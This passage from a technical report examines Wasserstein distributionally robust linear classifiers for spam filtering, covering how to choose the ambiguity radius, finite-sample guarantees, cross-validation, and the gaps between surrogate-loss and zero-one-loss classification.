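Whether the ball contains P depends on the sample and on ε but not on w, so the bound still holds if the learner chooses w after inspecting the data and trying many weight vectors. The training loss T lacks this property, because for the w that minimises T, it is on average lower than the expected loss under P.

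A radius larger than necessary also protects against changes in the data after training. If P is within ε₀ of the empirical distribution and the learner uses a larger radius ε, then by the triangle inequality the ball contains every distribution within ε − ε₀ of P. The bound therefore still holds if the population of emails drifts by up to ε − ε₀ after training.

To find a sufficient ε, Shafieezadeh-Abadeh and colleagues assume that P has light tails. For some a > 1 and some finite A,

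E_P[exp(d^a)] ≤ A,

where d is the transport cost from a random example to a fixed reference point. Bounded inputs satisfy this, and so do Gaussian ones. The paper also lists exponential distributions, but that is a slip, since exp(x^a) grows faster than e^(−x) decays when a > 1. Raw word counts, with a few enormous emails among many short ones, could well violate the assumption.

Under light tails, a theorem of Fournier and Guillin bounds the probability that the ball misses P. For n ≥ 2 features and ε ≤ 1, this probability is at most

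c₁ exp(−c₂ N ε^(n+1)),

where c₁ and c₂ depend on a, A, n and the transport cost. Setting this equal to η and solving for ε gives the radius

ε_N(η) = ( log(c₁/η) / (c₂N) )^(1/(n+1)),

valid once N is at least log(c₁/η)/c₂. For smaller N the exponent is 1/a. *Learning the Center and Radius of Wasserstein Ambiguity Sets* (2026) calls this an a priori radius. It depends on N and η but not on the sample itself.

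The argument requires a finite κ. If κ = ∞, P is infinitely far from the empirical distribution unless the share of spam in the sample exactly equals the true share, so no finite radius is enough. Wu and colleagues avoid this problem when the inputs can lie anywhere. The margin of an example is w·(yx), so the loss depends on the example only through the signed input yx. They show that, as the joint distribution ranges over the ball with fixed labels, the distribution of yx ranges over exactly the ball of the same radius in n dimensions. So it is enough for this n-dimensional ball to contain the true distribution of yx.

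### Why this radius shrinks so slowly

Because the exponent is 1/(n+1), halving the radius takes 2^(n+1) times as many examples. That is 2¹¹ = 2,048 times as many with 10 features, and about two million times as many with 20. Shafieezadeh-Abadeh and colleagues give the factor as 2ⁿ in a remark, or 1,024 for 10 features. This does not follow from their formula, but it does follow from the signed-input argument, which has one dimension fewer. With either factor, a thousand times more data roughly halves the radius for 10 features.

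A better proof would not help much. Any transport plan from P to a distribution on the N training examples moves all of P's probability to those examples, so the Wasserstein distance is at least the average distance from a new email to the nearest training email. That distance is large in high dimensions. Suppose the inputs have 10 features and are uniform on a cube with side 1, and distance is Euclidean. A 10-dimensional ball of radius r has volume 2.55 r¹⁰, so the balls of radius r around the N training inputs cover at most a fraction 2.55 N r¹⁰ of the cube. The average distance to the nearest example is therefore at least 0.41 for any 1,000 training examples and at least 0.21 for any million.

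The curse of dimensionality is milder in special cases, such as when every feature is categorical. P is then supported on finitely many points, and Shafieezadeh-Abadeh and colleagues note that this makes faster rates possible.

The constants are also hard to use in practice because they depend on the tails of P, which the learner doesn't know. *A Unified Perspective on Conformal Prediction and Wasserstein Distributionally Robust Optimization* (2026) makes this point about theoretical radii generally, and adds that they can be much too conservative in finite samples.

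### Bounding the loss without covering P

A learner needs the worst-case loss over the ball to be at least as large as the true loss. This holds whenever the ball contains P, but Kuhn and colleagues stress that containing P is not necessary. The ball can miss P and still contain a distribution on which w does at least as badly as on P.

With fixed labels and unrestricted inputs, the worst-case loss is T(w) + ε · lip(L)‖w‖*, which is at least R(w) when ε · lip(L)‖w‖* is at least R(w) − T(w). If w is fixed before anyone sees the data, R(w) − T(w) is the error of an ordinary sample average, which by the central limit theorem is of order 1/√N, whatever the number of features. In the cube example, the margin has a standard deviation of at most 0.289‖w‖ and the hinge loss varies no more than the margin, so for such a w and N = 1,000, a radius of 1.645 × 0.289/√1000 ≈ 0.015 gives about 95% confidence.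 A ball would need a radius of at least 0.41 to contain P.

Wu and colleagues reach the same conclusion for Wasserstein distances of every type. For a given w, the possible distributions of the margin form a one-dimensional ball of radius ε‖w‖* around the empirical margins, and in one dimension the empirical distribution approaches the true one at the rate 1/√N.

This argument does not yet cover the trained classifier ŵ. Wu and colleagues extend their fixed-w theorem to ŵ by substituting it into the formula, but that step is invalid. ŵ depends on the sample, and when a 95% guarantee holds for each w separately, the samples on which it fails can differ from one w to another, as in the coin-flip example at the start of this report. Their later theorems fix this with a grid. The learner restricts w to a bounded set and picks finitely many weight vectors so that every permitted w is within 1/N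 of one of them. The number of grid points grows like a constant times N to the power n, and each must satisfy the fixed-w bound with a correspondingly smaller failure probability. Since the radius depends on the logarithm of that probability, the grid adds only a term of order n log N under the square root. Rounding w to the grid leaves a remainder of order 1/N in the bound.

### Bounds on the weights

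Theorem 4.6 of Shafieezadeh-Abadeh and colleagues gives a bound of this kind with no remainder. It applies to weight vectors in a set where ‖w‖* is at least some Ω₁ > 0 and where no coordinate differs by more than Ω₂ between any two members. For large enough N, the sufficient radius is

(2Ω₂ / (Ω₁√N)) · [ nA + √( (n log √N + log(c₃/η)) / c₄ ) ]

for the usual transport norms, where c₃ and c₄ depend on the tails. Apart from the slowly growing logarithm, four times the data halves this radius for any n. The radius itself still grows with n, and its constants are large. A is at least 1 by definition. If the set contains every w with ‖w‖* between Ω₁ and some upper limit, it includes vectors whose only non-zero weight is Ω₁ or −Ω₁, so the ratio Ω₂/Ω₁ is at least 2. With 10 features the radius is then at least 40/√N, so reaching 0.1 takes at least 160,000 examples.

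The proof requires a lower limit on ‖w‖* because the allowance ε‖w‖* vanishes as w approaches zero, and the proof divides a sampling error by the smallest permitted norm. Shafieezadeh-Abadeh and colleagues acknowledge that this limit is restrictive for classification. It would also be awkward to impose during training, because the weight vectors with norm at least Ω₁ do not form a convex set. A learner can instead choose Ω₁ and Ω₂ in advance, train without them, and check afterwards whether ŵ satisfies both. The bound holds for all permitted w at once, so it covers ŵ if ŵ passes this check.

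Gao (2020), in *Finite-Sample Guarantees for Wasserstein Distributionally Robust Optimization*, does without the lower limit for linear rules with fixed labels and Euclidean transport. The risk in training is that some w fits accidents of the sample, and one can measure that risk by how well linear rules fit pure noise. Attach a random sign σ_i to each input. The best fit that a w of length at most r can achieve is r times the length of (1/N) Σ_i σ_i x_i, and the root mean square of that length is √(E‖x‖²/N). Gao applies this measure separately to shorter and longer weight vectors, so that the allowance for error grows with ‖w‖, as the penalty does. The result is

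R(w) ≤ T(w) + ε‖w‖ + remainder, for every w with ‖w‖ ≤ B,

with ε of order 1/√N and a remainder of order 1/N. It requires E[exp(a‖x‖²)] to be finite for some a > 0.

Gao's formula for the radius includes the typical length of an input but not the number of features, n. If a learner standardises every feature to variance 1, then E‖x‖² equals n and the radius grows like √n.

Gao's constants are explicit, so we can evaluate them for the cube with 10 features. The table uses 95% confidence and weight vectors of length up to 10.

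| Radius needed for | N = 1,000 | N = 1,000,000 |
|---|---|---|
| A ball that contains P | at least 0.41 | at least 0.21 |
| Gao's bound, all w at once | 0.38 | 0.012 |
| One w fixed in advance | 0.015 | 0.0005 |

With a thousand examples the better theorem hardly helps. For these inputs the average of y_i x_i has length about 0.3 at most, and at any larger radius hinge-loss training returns w = 0, as the previous section showed. That classifier's expected loss is exactly 1, so the guarantee is true but useless. With a million examples Gao's radius is small enough to train a useful classifier, while the radius needed for the ball to contain P is still close to the one at which training returns w = 0.

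### Exact bounds for bounded data

*Exact Generalization Guarantees for (Regularized) Wasserstein Distributionally Robust Models* (Azizian, Iutzeler and Malick, 2023) removes the remainder in more general settings by assuming bounded data. It proves the bound for type-2 balls with a radius of order 1/√N. The loss must have smooth derivatives, which rules out the hinge loss but not the logloss. The radius also has an upper limit, but this barely depends on N, so a learner may keep the radius fixed as the data grow. If ε exceeds the minimum radius ε_N, the bound covers every distribution Q whose squared distance from P is at most ε(ε − ε_N). At twice the minimum, it covers all shifts up to about 1.4ε_N.

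According to *Statistical Properties of Robust Learning under Distributional Shifts* (2026), most existing bounds need the radius to shrink to zero as the sample grows, so they offer no lasting protection against a change in the population.

*Universal generalization guarantees for Wasserstein distributionally robust models* (Le and Malick, 2024) extends the exact bound to type-1 distances, the hinge loss and finite label-flip costs, all of which matter here. The theorem also depends on a critical radius. Each permitted w has an average distance from P to the nearest point where its loss is largest, and the critical radius is the smallest of these averages. With a budget beyond this radius, the adversary can move all the mass of P to the worst points for some w, and the worst-case loss of that w no longer depends on the data. This happened at ε = 2.75 in the four-point example with inputs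 between −2 and 2.

Le and Malick require the critical radius to be positive. The rule w = 0 has the same loss everywhere, so every point is a worst point and the average distance is zero. Their condition therefore excludes w = 0. They also require the set of weights to be closed and bounded, so ‖w‖ has a positive lower limit. This is another form of the lower limit of Shafieezadeh-Abadeh and colleagues.

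The constants are again far from practical. The radius must exceed α/√N, where α contains 48 times a product of two quantities that measure the size and variety of the losses. Even if that product and the critical radius were both 1, the theorem would need more than 16 × 48² = 36,864 examples. Le and Malick also show that, for type-1 distances and a moderate radius ε, the worst-case loss exceeds the true loss by at most a constant times ε + α/√N. So with ε of order 1/√N, the worst-case loss is a valid upper bound on the true loss and gets tighter as N grows.

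| Guarantee | Rate for ε | Main conditions | Remainder |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ball contains P | N^(−1/(n+1)) | Light tails, finite κ | None |
| Shafieezadeh-Abadeh and colleagues, Theorem 4.6 | √(log N / N) | Light tails, ‖w‖* bounded above and below | None |
| Wu and colleagues | √(log N / N) | Any type, same limits on w | Order 1/N |
| Gao, linear rules | 1/√N | Type-1, Gaussian-like tails, ‖w‖ bounded above | Order 1/N |
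| Azizian and colleagues | 1/√N | Type-2, smooth losses, bounded data | None |
| Le and Malick | 1/√N | Bounded data, weights away from zero | None |

### Covering the best rule instead

Blanchet, Kang and Murthy choose the radius by a method they call profile inference. As Gao summarises it, the method takes the smallest radius for which the ball contains, with high probability, at least one distribution, not necessarily P, under which a truly best decision is optimal. It does not aim to bound the loss from above.

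For a linear classifier with a smooth loss, a weight vector w is optimal under Q when the expected gradient E_Q[L'(y(w·x)) yx] is zero. Let w° be the best weight vector under P. Its average gradient on the training data differs from zero by an amount of order 1/√N, and shifting the examples by an amount of the same order is enough to make it zero. The shift only has to correct n averages, one per feature, rather than reproduce all of P, so the required radius is also of order 1/√N for a fixed number of features.

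The weight vectors that are optimal for some distribution in such a ball form a confidence region for w°. The main result holds in the limit of many examples with n fixed, but Gao points out that robust methods are most attractive when examples are few. Profile inference is good evidence that 1/√N is the right scale for ε, but it gives no guarantee on the loss of a particular classifier.

### What happens as the data grow

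With a suitable sequence of radii, the robust classifier approaches the best linear rule for the chosen loss as the sample size N grows, a property called asymptotic consistency. Kuhn and colleagues require failure probabilities η_N with a finite sum and radii ε_N(η_N) that tend to zero. One choice is η_N = exp(−√N), for which log(c₁/η_N)/N is about 1/√N, so the radius tends to zero.

Because the η_N have a finite sum, the ball fails to contain P only finitely many times as N grows, with probability 1. From then on every distribution in the ball is within 2ε_N of P. Suppose the inputs are bounded and let K be the most by which the loss of the best rule w° can rise per unit of transport, label flips included. Then

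R(w°) ≤ R(ŵ) ≤ Ĵ ≤ R(w°) + 2Kε_N.

The first inequality holds because w° is the best rule, and the second holds because the ball contains P. The third holds because ŵ minimises the worst-case loss, so Ĵ is no larger than the worst-case loss of w°. As ε_N shrinks, the true loss of ŵ and the reported loss Ĵ both approach R(w°).

This says nothing about speed, and radii of this kind shrink extremely slowly. Gao's bound gives a better rate for fixed labels:

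R(ŵ) − R(w°) ≤ ε‖w°‖ + [T(w°) − R(w°)] + remainder.

Each term is of order 1/√N or smaller. The first is the loss added by robustness, and it is larger when the best rule has large weights. With a million examples in the cube and a w° of length 5, this term is about 0.06.

If the radius does not shrink, the classifier approaches the rule with the smallest worst-case loss in a ball around P itself. A learner who expects the population to change may want this rule, but converging to it is not consistency. Consistency here means converging to the best linear rule for the surrogate loss, which can differ from the Bayes-optimal classifier.

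### Cross-validation, and which guarantees survive it

In practice, hardly anyone computes ε from these formulas. Shafieezadeh-Abadeh and colleagues themselves choose ε and κ by 5-fold cross-validation. They split the training data into five parts, train on four, measure performance on the fifth, and repeat until each part has been held out once. They then retrain on all the data using the pair (ε, κ) with the best average performance. With ten radii and five values of κ, this takes 250 training runs plus the final one.

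The candidate values of κ for handwritten digits are 0.1, 0.25, 0.5, 0.75 and ∞. Setting κ = ∞ gives ordinary norm regularisation, so including it allows that method to be selected from the data. In the tests on smaller data sets, the inputs are standardised first. Because κ is a distance in input units, this also makes it easier to reuse one grid.

Cross-validation looks for the radius that performs best on unseen data, which is different from the radius at which the bound becomes valid. *Wasserstein Distributionally Robust Quantile Regression* reports an experiment with type-2 balls and between 10 and 10,000 examples. It records the radius that cross-validation selects, the radius that minimises the loss on test data, and the smallest radius at which the bound holds in at least 95% of trials.

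Some of the theory still applies when ε and κ are chosen from the data. A larger ε or a smaller κ enlarges the ball and so raises the worst-case loss. If the bound holds at some radius for a given sample, it therefore holds for that sample at every larger radius and every smaller κ. Gao's bound assumes fixed labels, which give the smallest ball, so for unrestricted inputs and the same Euclidean norm it holds for every κ, including one chosen from the data. It also holds for an ε chosen from the data, provided that ε is at least the certified radius. Usually the selected radius will be far smaller, and then the true loss may still be below Ĵ, but no theorem guarantees it. *A Unified Perspective on Conformal Prediction and Wasserstein Distributionally Robust Optimization* makes this point for any radius picked by a heuristic.

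The same work also suggests that the size of the correction in conformal prediction, which sets error margins from a separate calibration sample, can serve as a starting value for ε. This value is not a certified radius, because conformal prediction controls one quantile of the errors, not the distance between P and the data.

When cross-validation chooses ε, the classifier can be consistent only if the grid includes ε = 0 or its smallest radius shrinks to zero as N grows. A fixed, positive smallest radius leaves a penalty that never disappears, however many training emails there are.

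However ε is chosen, Ĵ is an upper bound on the expected loss of ŵ under every distribution within Wasserstein distance ε of the training data, because this guarantee involves no probability. It can be read as a stress test of known severity, whether or not P is one of those distributions.

The simplest way to get a statistical guarantee after tuning is to test the classifier on held-out data, which requires no Wasserstein theory. Suppose the learner sets aside 1,000 emails, tunes and trains on the rest, and finds 40 mistakes among the 1,000. An exact binomial calculation then puts the misclassification probability below about 5.2% with 95% confidence, regardless of the number of features or how heavy-tailed the data are. If the learner had used those same emails to pick the best of 50 trained classifiers, dividing the 5% failure probability among the 50 would raise the limit to about 6.3%.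 The guarantee applies only if future emails come from the same P, and the 1,000 labelled emails cannot be used for training. Losing them matters most when labelled data are scarce, which is also when robust training has most to offer.

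## How close the result comes to the Bayes-optimal classifier

We can use a held-out test to show that a spam filter misclassifies at most 5% of emails, but not to find out whether a better filter exists. The best possible filter, the Bayes-optimal classifier, depends on the unknown distribution P. Kuhn and colleagues offer the robust problem as a substitute and call its solutions "promising near-optimal scoring functions". The optimum they mean is w°, the weight vector with the smallest expected loss E_P[L(y(w·x))] among linear rules. The robust solution approaches w° as the data grow, but w° can classify far worse than the Bayes-optimal classifier.

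### Three gaps

Let err(w) be the misclassification probability of w under P, err* that of the Bayes-optimal classifier, and w′ the linear rule with the lowest misclassification probability. The distance from the trained rule ŵ to the Bayes-optimal classifier, err(ŵ) − err*, is the sum of three differences:

| Gap | Difference | Where it comes from |
|---|---|---|
| Finite-data gap | err(ŵ) − err(w°) | The learner sees N examples instead of P |
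| Surrogate gap | err(w°) − err(w′) | Training minimises L instead of the zero-one loss |
| Linearity gap | err(w′) − err* | The rule has to be linear |

Bartlett, Jordan and McAuliffe distinguish the same three sources of error in *Convexity, Classification, and Risk Bounds* (2006). The surrogate and linearity gaps depend on P, the loss and the features, so collecting more emails does not reduce them. The Wasserstein ball describes how far P may be from the training data, so it addresses only the finite-data gap.

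The previous section gave rates at which the expected loss of ŵ approaches that of w°. The misclassification probability of ŵ also converges to that of w° if w° is the only minimiser, is not zero, and has no probability mass on its decision boundary. With finite data, the gap in misclassification probability can be negative, because w° minimises the expected value of L, not of the zero-one loss.

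### A pattern that no linear rule can learn

Suppose an email has two features, each equal to −1 or +1, and all four combinations are equally likely. The label is the product of the features, so an email is spam exactly when they agree. The input determines the label, so the Bayes error is 0.

A linear rule w = (a, b) has margins a + b and −(a + b) on the two spam emails, and a − b and b − a on the two legitimate ones. In each pair, one margin is positive and the other negative, unless both are zero. Every linear rule without ties therefore errs half the time, and a rule with ties does worse because ties count as errors.

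The robust solution is w = 0, because the average of yx over these four emails is zero, which makes w = 0 optimal for any convex loss (see the section on convex programs). This holds at every radius and for every label-flip cost κ. With unrestricted inputs and a positive radius, w = 0 is the only solution for the hinge loss, the smooth hinge loss and the logloss.

Adding an intercept improves the best linear rule but not the trained one. The rule that predicts spam when x₁ + x₂ − 1 is positive classifies three of the four emails correctly, an error of 25%. But the average of yx is still zero in every coordinate, including the constant feature that supplies the intercept, so training still returns w = 0.

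Adding the product x₁x₂ as a third feature removes the problem. The rule w = (0, 0, 1) gives every email a margin of 1. With fixed labels, the hinge loss and any of the usual norms, it is the robust solution for radii ε below 1, with a worst-case loss of ε. A polynomial kernel of degree 2 includes this product automatically. The linearity gap therefore depends on the chosen features, and a richer set can shrink it but adds weights to estimate. It also lets the adversary make some unrealistic changes, such as altering the third feature without altering the first two.

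### What calibration guarantees

The case for surrogate losses begins at a single input. Let η be the probability that the label there is +1. A rule that gives this input the score α has expected loss

ηL(α) + (1 − η)L(−α).

Bartlett and colleagues call a loss classification-calibrated if, for every η other than ½, the infimum of the expected loss over scores that are zero or have the wrong sign is strictly greater than the infimum over all scores. For the hinge loss with η = 0.7, a score α between −1 and 1 has expected loss 1 − 0.4α, which falls to 0.6 at α = 1. A zero or negative score has expected loss of at least 1, so minimising the hinge loss at this input gives the more probable label.

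Bartlett and colleagues prove that a convex loss is calibrated exactly when it is differentiable at zero and has a negative slope there. All three standard surrogates meet this condition. A loss equal to exp(−2z) for negative z and exp(−z) for positive z is strictly convex and decreasing, but it is not calibrated because it has a corner at zero. For η = 0.6, the score that minimises its expected value is 0, which does not show which label is more probable.

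Calibration also gives a bound. Let R(f) be the expected loss of any scoring function f and R* the lowest expected loss over all scoring functions. For the hinge loss,

err(f) − err* ≤ R(f) − R*.

For the logloss, the general theorem of Bartlett and colleagues implies that (err(f) − err*)²/2 is at most R(f) − R*. So if the expected loss is within 0.01 of its minimum, the error is guaranteed to be within 0.01 of the Bayes error for the hinge loss, but only within 0.14 for the logloss.

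R* is the minimum over all measurable functions. Bartlett and colleagues chose this definition to isolate the effect of the surrogate from the effects of sample size and a limited class of rules. But for linear rules, R(w°) usually exceeds R*, and this excess stays in the bound however much data the learner has. In the product example with two features, the lowest hinge loss is 0 over all functions and 1 over linear rules, so the bound allows any error rate.

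Under the logloss, the best score at an input is the log-odds of spam, log(η/(1 − η)). If the log-odds equal w·x for some w, as logistic regression assumes, then that w is w° and it predicts the more probable label everywhere, so the surrogate and linearity gaps are both zero.

With the hinge loss, the robust classifier can also match the Bayes-optimal one. Suppose half of all emails are spam, and spam and legitimate inputs are Gaussian with means μ and −μ and the same covariance σ²I. The Bayes-optimal classifier is then the sign of μ·x. The margin of a weight vector w is Gaussian with mean w·μ and standard deviation σ‖w‖₂. Among weight vectors of a given length, the one pointing along μ has the largest mean margin and the same spread as the rest, so it has the lowest expected loss for any non-increasing L. With Euclidean transport and fixed labels, the penalty depends only on the length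 of w, so the robust solution for a ball around P itself points along μ for every radius below ‖μ‖ and classifies exactly as the Bayes-optimal rule does. If ‖μ‖ = 2σ, both misclassify 2.3% of emails.

### A linear rule that is wrong nine times out of ten

Outside such cases, minimising a calibrated loss over linear rules can produce a very poor classifier. Suppose there is one feature and no intercept. 90% of the probability mass is at x = 0.1 with label +1, and 10% is at x = 10 with label −1. Any positive w classifies the large group correctly and misclassifies the other 10%. The Bayes error is 0 because each input has only one label.

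| w | Expected hinge loss | Misclassified |
|---|---|---|
| −0.1 | 0.909 | 90% |
| 0 | 1 | 100% (ties) |
| 1 | 1.91 | 10% |
| 10 | 10.1 | 10% |

The minimum is at w = −0.1, which misclassifies nine emails out of ten. The linearity gap is 0.1 and the surrogate gap is 0.8. The hinge loss of an error grows with its distance from the boundary, so one error at x = 10 outweighs many small gains at x = 0.1.

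Minimizing any other calibrated convex loss also gives a negative w. The slope of the expected loss at w = 0 is L′(0) times the mean of yx, and that mean is 0.9 × 0.1 − 0.1 × 10 = −0.91. Since L′(0) is negative for any such loss, the slope is positive and the minimum lies at w < 0.

A larger radius never corrects the sign of w. By convexity, the expected hinge loss of a positive w is at least 1 + 0.91w, which exceeds the loss at w = 0, and the adversary can only increase it. With κ = ∞, training returns w = −0.1 for radii below 0.91 and w = 0 for larger ones. A finite κ gives the adversary more options, but a positive w still has a higher loss than w = 0, so no label-flip cost produces a positive weight.

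More data also makes the classifier worse here. With five training emails, there is a 59% chance (0.9⁵) that none has x = 10. Training with ε = 0.05 then returns w = 10, which misclassifies only 10% of new emails, and the finite-data gap is −0.8. With 100 emails, more than 99.9% of samples contain at least two emails with x = 10, which is enough to make the weight negative at this radius.

An intercept would fix this example, because the rule 5 − x separates the two groups. Ben-David, Loker and colleagues (2012), in *Minimizing The Misclassification Error Rate Using a Surrogate Convex Loss*, give a version that an intercept does not fix. For small numbers ν and M, they place

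- mass ν/2 at x = −1 with label +1 and mass ν/2 at x = 1 with label −1,
- mass (1 − ν)/2 at x = M with label +1 and mass (1 − ν)/2 at x = −M with label −1.

Predicting the sign of x has error ν. If M is small enough, the linear rule that minimises a calibrated convex loss predicts the opposite sign and has error 1 − ν. Setting ν = 0.1 and M = 0.01 gives a symmetric version of the example above, scaled down by ten, in which the best intercept is zero. Since ν can be arbitrarily small, minimising a convex loss can give an error close to 1 even when another linear rule is nearly perfectly accurate.

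The trouble arises only when most of the data lie very close to the boundary compared with the outliers. Ben-David and colleagues therefore study the case where a good linear rule has a large margin on most of the data. Suppose every input has length at most 1, and some w of length at most B has a margin of at least 1 on all but a share ν of the mass. They show that the minimiser of the hinge loss then errs on at most a share (B + 1)ν. The margins of w lie between −B and B, so its hinge loss is at most B + 1 on the share ν and zero elsewhere, which gives an expected loss of at most (B + 1)ν. The minimiser's expected loss is no larger, and it bounds the error rate because every misclassified point has a hinge loss of at least 1.

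With ν = 0.01 and B = 9, the guarantee is an error rate of at most 10%. No convex loss can improve it by more than a factor of two, because for each one there are distributions on which the minimiser errs about 5% of the time or more. Some losses are much worse: the lower bound grows with B² for the squared hinge loss and exponentially for the exponential loss. The logloss behaves much like the hinge loss when B is large. In the 90/10 example, rescaled to unit length, a margin of 1 on the large group needs B = 100. The guarantee is then 101 × 0.1 = 10.1, which is vacuous because an error rate can't exceed 1.

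The same argument applies to the robust problem. With fixed labels and Euclidean transport, the worst-case hinge loss of the good rule on such training data is at most (B + 1)ν + εB, where ν is now a share of the training examples. The robust solution's worst-case hinge loss is no larger, and the hinge loss is never below the zero-one loss, so ŵ errs with probability at most (B + 1)ν + εB under every distribution in the ball. With ν = 0.01, B = 9 and ε = 0.005, the bound is 14.5%.

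### The zero-one loss inside the ball

A learner can avoid the surrogate gap by using the zero-one loss directly and minimising the worst-case misclassification probability over the ball. Ho-Nguyen and Wright (2021) analyse this problem for κ = ∞ in *Adversarial Classification via Distributional Robustness with Wasserstein Ambiguity*.

For a fixed w, let d_i = max{0, m_i}/‖w‖* be the distance from example i to the nearest input that w misclassifies, which is zero if w already misclassifies example i. Moving a correct example further than d_i doesn't raise its loss above 1. The adversary therefore moves correct examples to the boundary, nearest first, until the budget runs out, usually when only part of the last example's probability mass has been moved. Under the hinge loss or the logloss, by contrast, an adversary that can flip labels starts with the examples the classifier gets most confidently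 right.

In the 90/10 case, a positive w misclassifies 10% of the probability mass, and the other 90% lies at distance 0.1 from the decision boundary, so its worst-case error is 0.1 + 10ε until it reaches 1. A negative w misclassifies 90%, and the remaining 10% lies at distance 10, so its worst-case error is 0.9 + 0.1ε.

| ε | Worst-case error, w > 0 | Worst-case error, w < 0 | Better sign |
|---|---|---|---|
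| 0 | 0.1 | 0.9 | Positive |
| 0.02 | 0.3 | 0.902 | Positive |
| 0.05 | 0.6 | 0.905 | Positive |
| 0.08 | 0.9 | 0.908 | Positive |
| 0.1 | 1 | 0.91 | Negative |

The two lines cross at ε = 0.8/9.9 ≈ 0.081. Below that radius, the zero-one loss gives the right sign, while no convex surrogate gives the right sign at any radius. Above it, the zero-one loss gives the wrong sign because the adversary can push the entire large group over the boundary. So the zero-one loss removes the surrogate gap only if the radius is small compared with the distance between the data and the boundary.

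For a small radius ε, Ho-Nguyen and Wright show that the solution misclassifies as few training examples as possible and, among the rules that do so, has the largest distance γ from the boundary to the nearest correctly classified example. Its worst-case error is ρ + ε/γ, where ρ is the smallest possible training error. The solution extends the maximum-margin classifier, which separates two classes with the widest possible gap, to data that no linear rule separates.

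The theorem holds for ε below γ times the smallest possible increase in training error. In the 90/10 case, the next attainable error after 0.1 is 0.9, so the threshold is 0.8 × 0.1 = 0.08, just under the true crossing point. For N distinct examples, the smallest increase is 1/N, so the threshold is γ/N, or 0.0001 with a thousand emails and γ = 0.1. Within that radius, the adversary cannot move even one whole example to the boundary, so the maximum-margin result applies to a ball much smaller than most learners would choose.

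For larger radii, the margin of the single nearest example matters less. Let ρ now be the optimal worst-case error. Ho-Nguyen and Wright show that the best classifier maximises the average distance to the boundary over the closest share ρ of the examples. This average is a form of conditional value-at-risk. In the 90/10 case with ε = 0.05, ρ is 0.6. For a positive w, the closest 60% are 10% at distance 0 and 50% at distance 0.1, and moving them all to the boundary uses exactly the budget of 0.05. For a negative w, the closest 60% are all errors, so their average distance is 0.

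This behaviour depends on the geometry of the inputs. In a Kullback–Leibler ball the adversary can only reweight the training examples, so the worst-case error is an increasing function of the training error. Ho-Nguyen and Wright note that such balls yield the same classifiers as minimising the training error. Two classifiers with equal training error would have the same worst-case error even if their distances to the data were very different.

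### Bounding the error of a fixed classifier

A learner who has already trained a classifier with a surrogate loss can still compute its worst-case misclassification probability. Theorem 5.2 of Shafieezadeh-Abadeh and colleagues gives it as a linear program, which also allows label flips:

minimise over λ and non-negative r_i, t_i, s_i: λε + (1/N) Σ_i s_i

subject to, for every example i,

s_i ≥ 1 − r_i m_i

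s_i ≥ 1 + t_i m_i − κλ

r_i‖w‖* ≤ λ and t_i‖w‖* ≤ λ.

Since w is fixed, the margins m_i and the norm ‖w‖* are constants. For a misclassified example, the best choice is r_i = 0, which gives s_i = 1. For a correctly classified one, it is r_i = λ/‖w‖* and t_i = 0, which gives s_i = max{0, 1 − λ · min{d_i, κ}}. The minimum appears because the adversary can turn a correct example into an error either by moving it a distance d_i or by flipping its label, which counts as a distance of κ. All correctly classified examples further than κ from the boundary are therefore equally vulnerable.

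A second linear program gives the lowest misclassification probability in the ball by moving probability mass to correct errors, with the same budget as in the worst case. In the 90/10 case with ε = 0.05 and fixed labels, the error of a positive w lies between 0.095 and 0.6, and that of a negative w between 0.4 and 0.905. Because these intervals overlap, we can't tell from them which sign is better at this radius, even though a negative w makes nine times as many training errors.

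If the ball contains P, the true error lies in the interval. Shafieezadeh-Abadeh and colleagues turn this into a confidence interval that holds even when w depends on the training data. For a confidence level of 1 − η they use the radius for η/2, but the smaller radius for η is enough, because both ends of the interval hold whenever the ball contains P. With many features, either radius shrinks very slowly as the sample grows, as the previous section explained, so the interval is wide.

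The worst-case error grows faster with ε when more correctly classified examples lie near the decision boundary. Suppose the distances d_i of these examples from the boundary have a continuous distribution, with density f near zero. Moving every example within distance t to the boundary adds about ft to the error and uses about ft²/2 of the budget, so a budget of ε adds about √(2fε) to the error. With f = 1, a radius of 0.005 adds 0.1. Le, Dao and colleagues (2025), in *Wasserstein Robust Classification Error*, credit Yang and Gao with relating the regularising effect of the zero-one ball to the radius and the density near the boundary.

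For a rule fixed in advance, the hinge loss needs a radius of order 1/√N to cover the sampling error, as the previous section showed. Because of the square root, a radius of order 1/N is enough under the zero-one loss if the density f is positive. For 1,000 emails, a 10% error rate and f = 1, a radius of about 0.0001 gives 95% confidence. Reusing a radius tuned for the hinge loss would give a far more pessimistic classifier.

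### The ramp loss and its many valleys

Training with the zero-one loss is harder than evaluating a fixed rule. In the linear program above, r_i multiplies the margin m_i, so if w also varies, the constraints are no longer convex. Ho-Nguyen and Wright find a neater form for κ = ∞. For fixed w, the worst-case error is

min over λ of { λε + (1/N) Σ_i max{0, 1 − λd_i} }.

Multiplying w by a positive number changes neither its predictions nor the distances d_i. The learner can therefore choose the length of w so that ‖w‖* = λ, which makes λd_i equal to max{0, m_i}. The two minimisations merge into

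minimise over w: (1/N) Σ_i ramp(m_i) + ε‖w‖*,

where ramp(z) is 1 for z ≤ 0, 1 − z for z between 0 and 1, and 0 for z ≥ 1. This is the capped hinge loss from the section on regularisation. The norm-penalty formula does not give that loss's own worst case, but minimised over w it gives the worst case of the zero-one loss.

The 90/10 case comes out right because the cap makes an error at x = 10 add the same loss as an error at x = 0.1. But the cap also makes the objective nonconvex. With ε = 0.05 the objective has local minima at w = −0.1, where it is 0.905, and at w = 10, where it is 0.6, and it rises to 1 between them at w = 0. Near zero it falls about 24 times as fast on the negative side, so steepest descent from w = 0 ends at the wrong minimum, w = −0.1. Starting from the ordinary hinge solution doesn't help, because that solution is also w = −0.1.

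This difficulty is not specific to the ramp formula. For a small enough radius, the optimal rule is one with the fewest training errors. Finding such a rule is NP-hard in general, as Ben-David and colleagues note, so a fast method for solving the robust zero-one problem for every data set and radius would be very surprising.

Ho-Nguyen and Wright mention mixed-integer programming, which finds the global minimum but becomes slow as the training set grows. They instead replace the ramp with a smooth approximation and use standard descent methods. For linearly separable data with a spherically symmetric input distribution, they prove that the ramp problem with a squared penalty has a single stationary point, the global minimum, so descent won't get stuck at a worse solution. These assumptions are strong, and the 90/10 case violates them because its inputs lie at only two points on one side of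 the boundary.

### When the worst-case loss puts classifiers in the wrong order

Learners also use worst-case losses to compare existing classifiers, for example to decide which of two is more robust. This works if a lower worst-case loss always means a lower worst-case error. Le and colleagues determine which losses have this property for label-preserving Wasserstein balls of every type and any number of classes.

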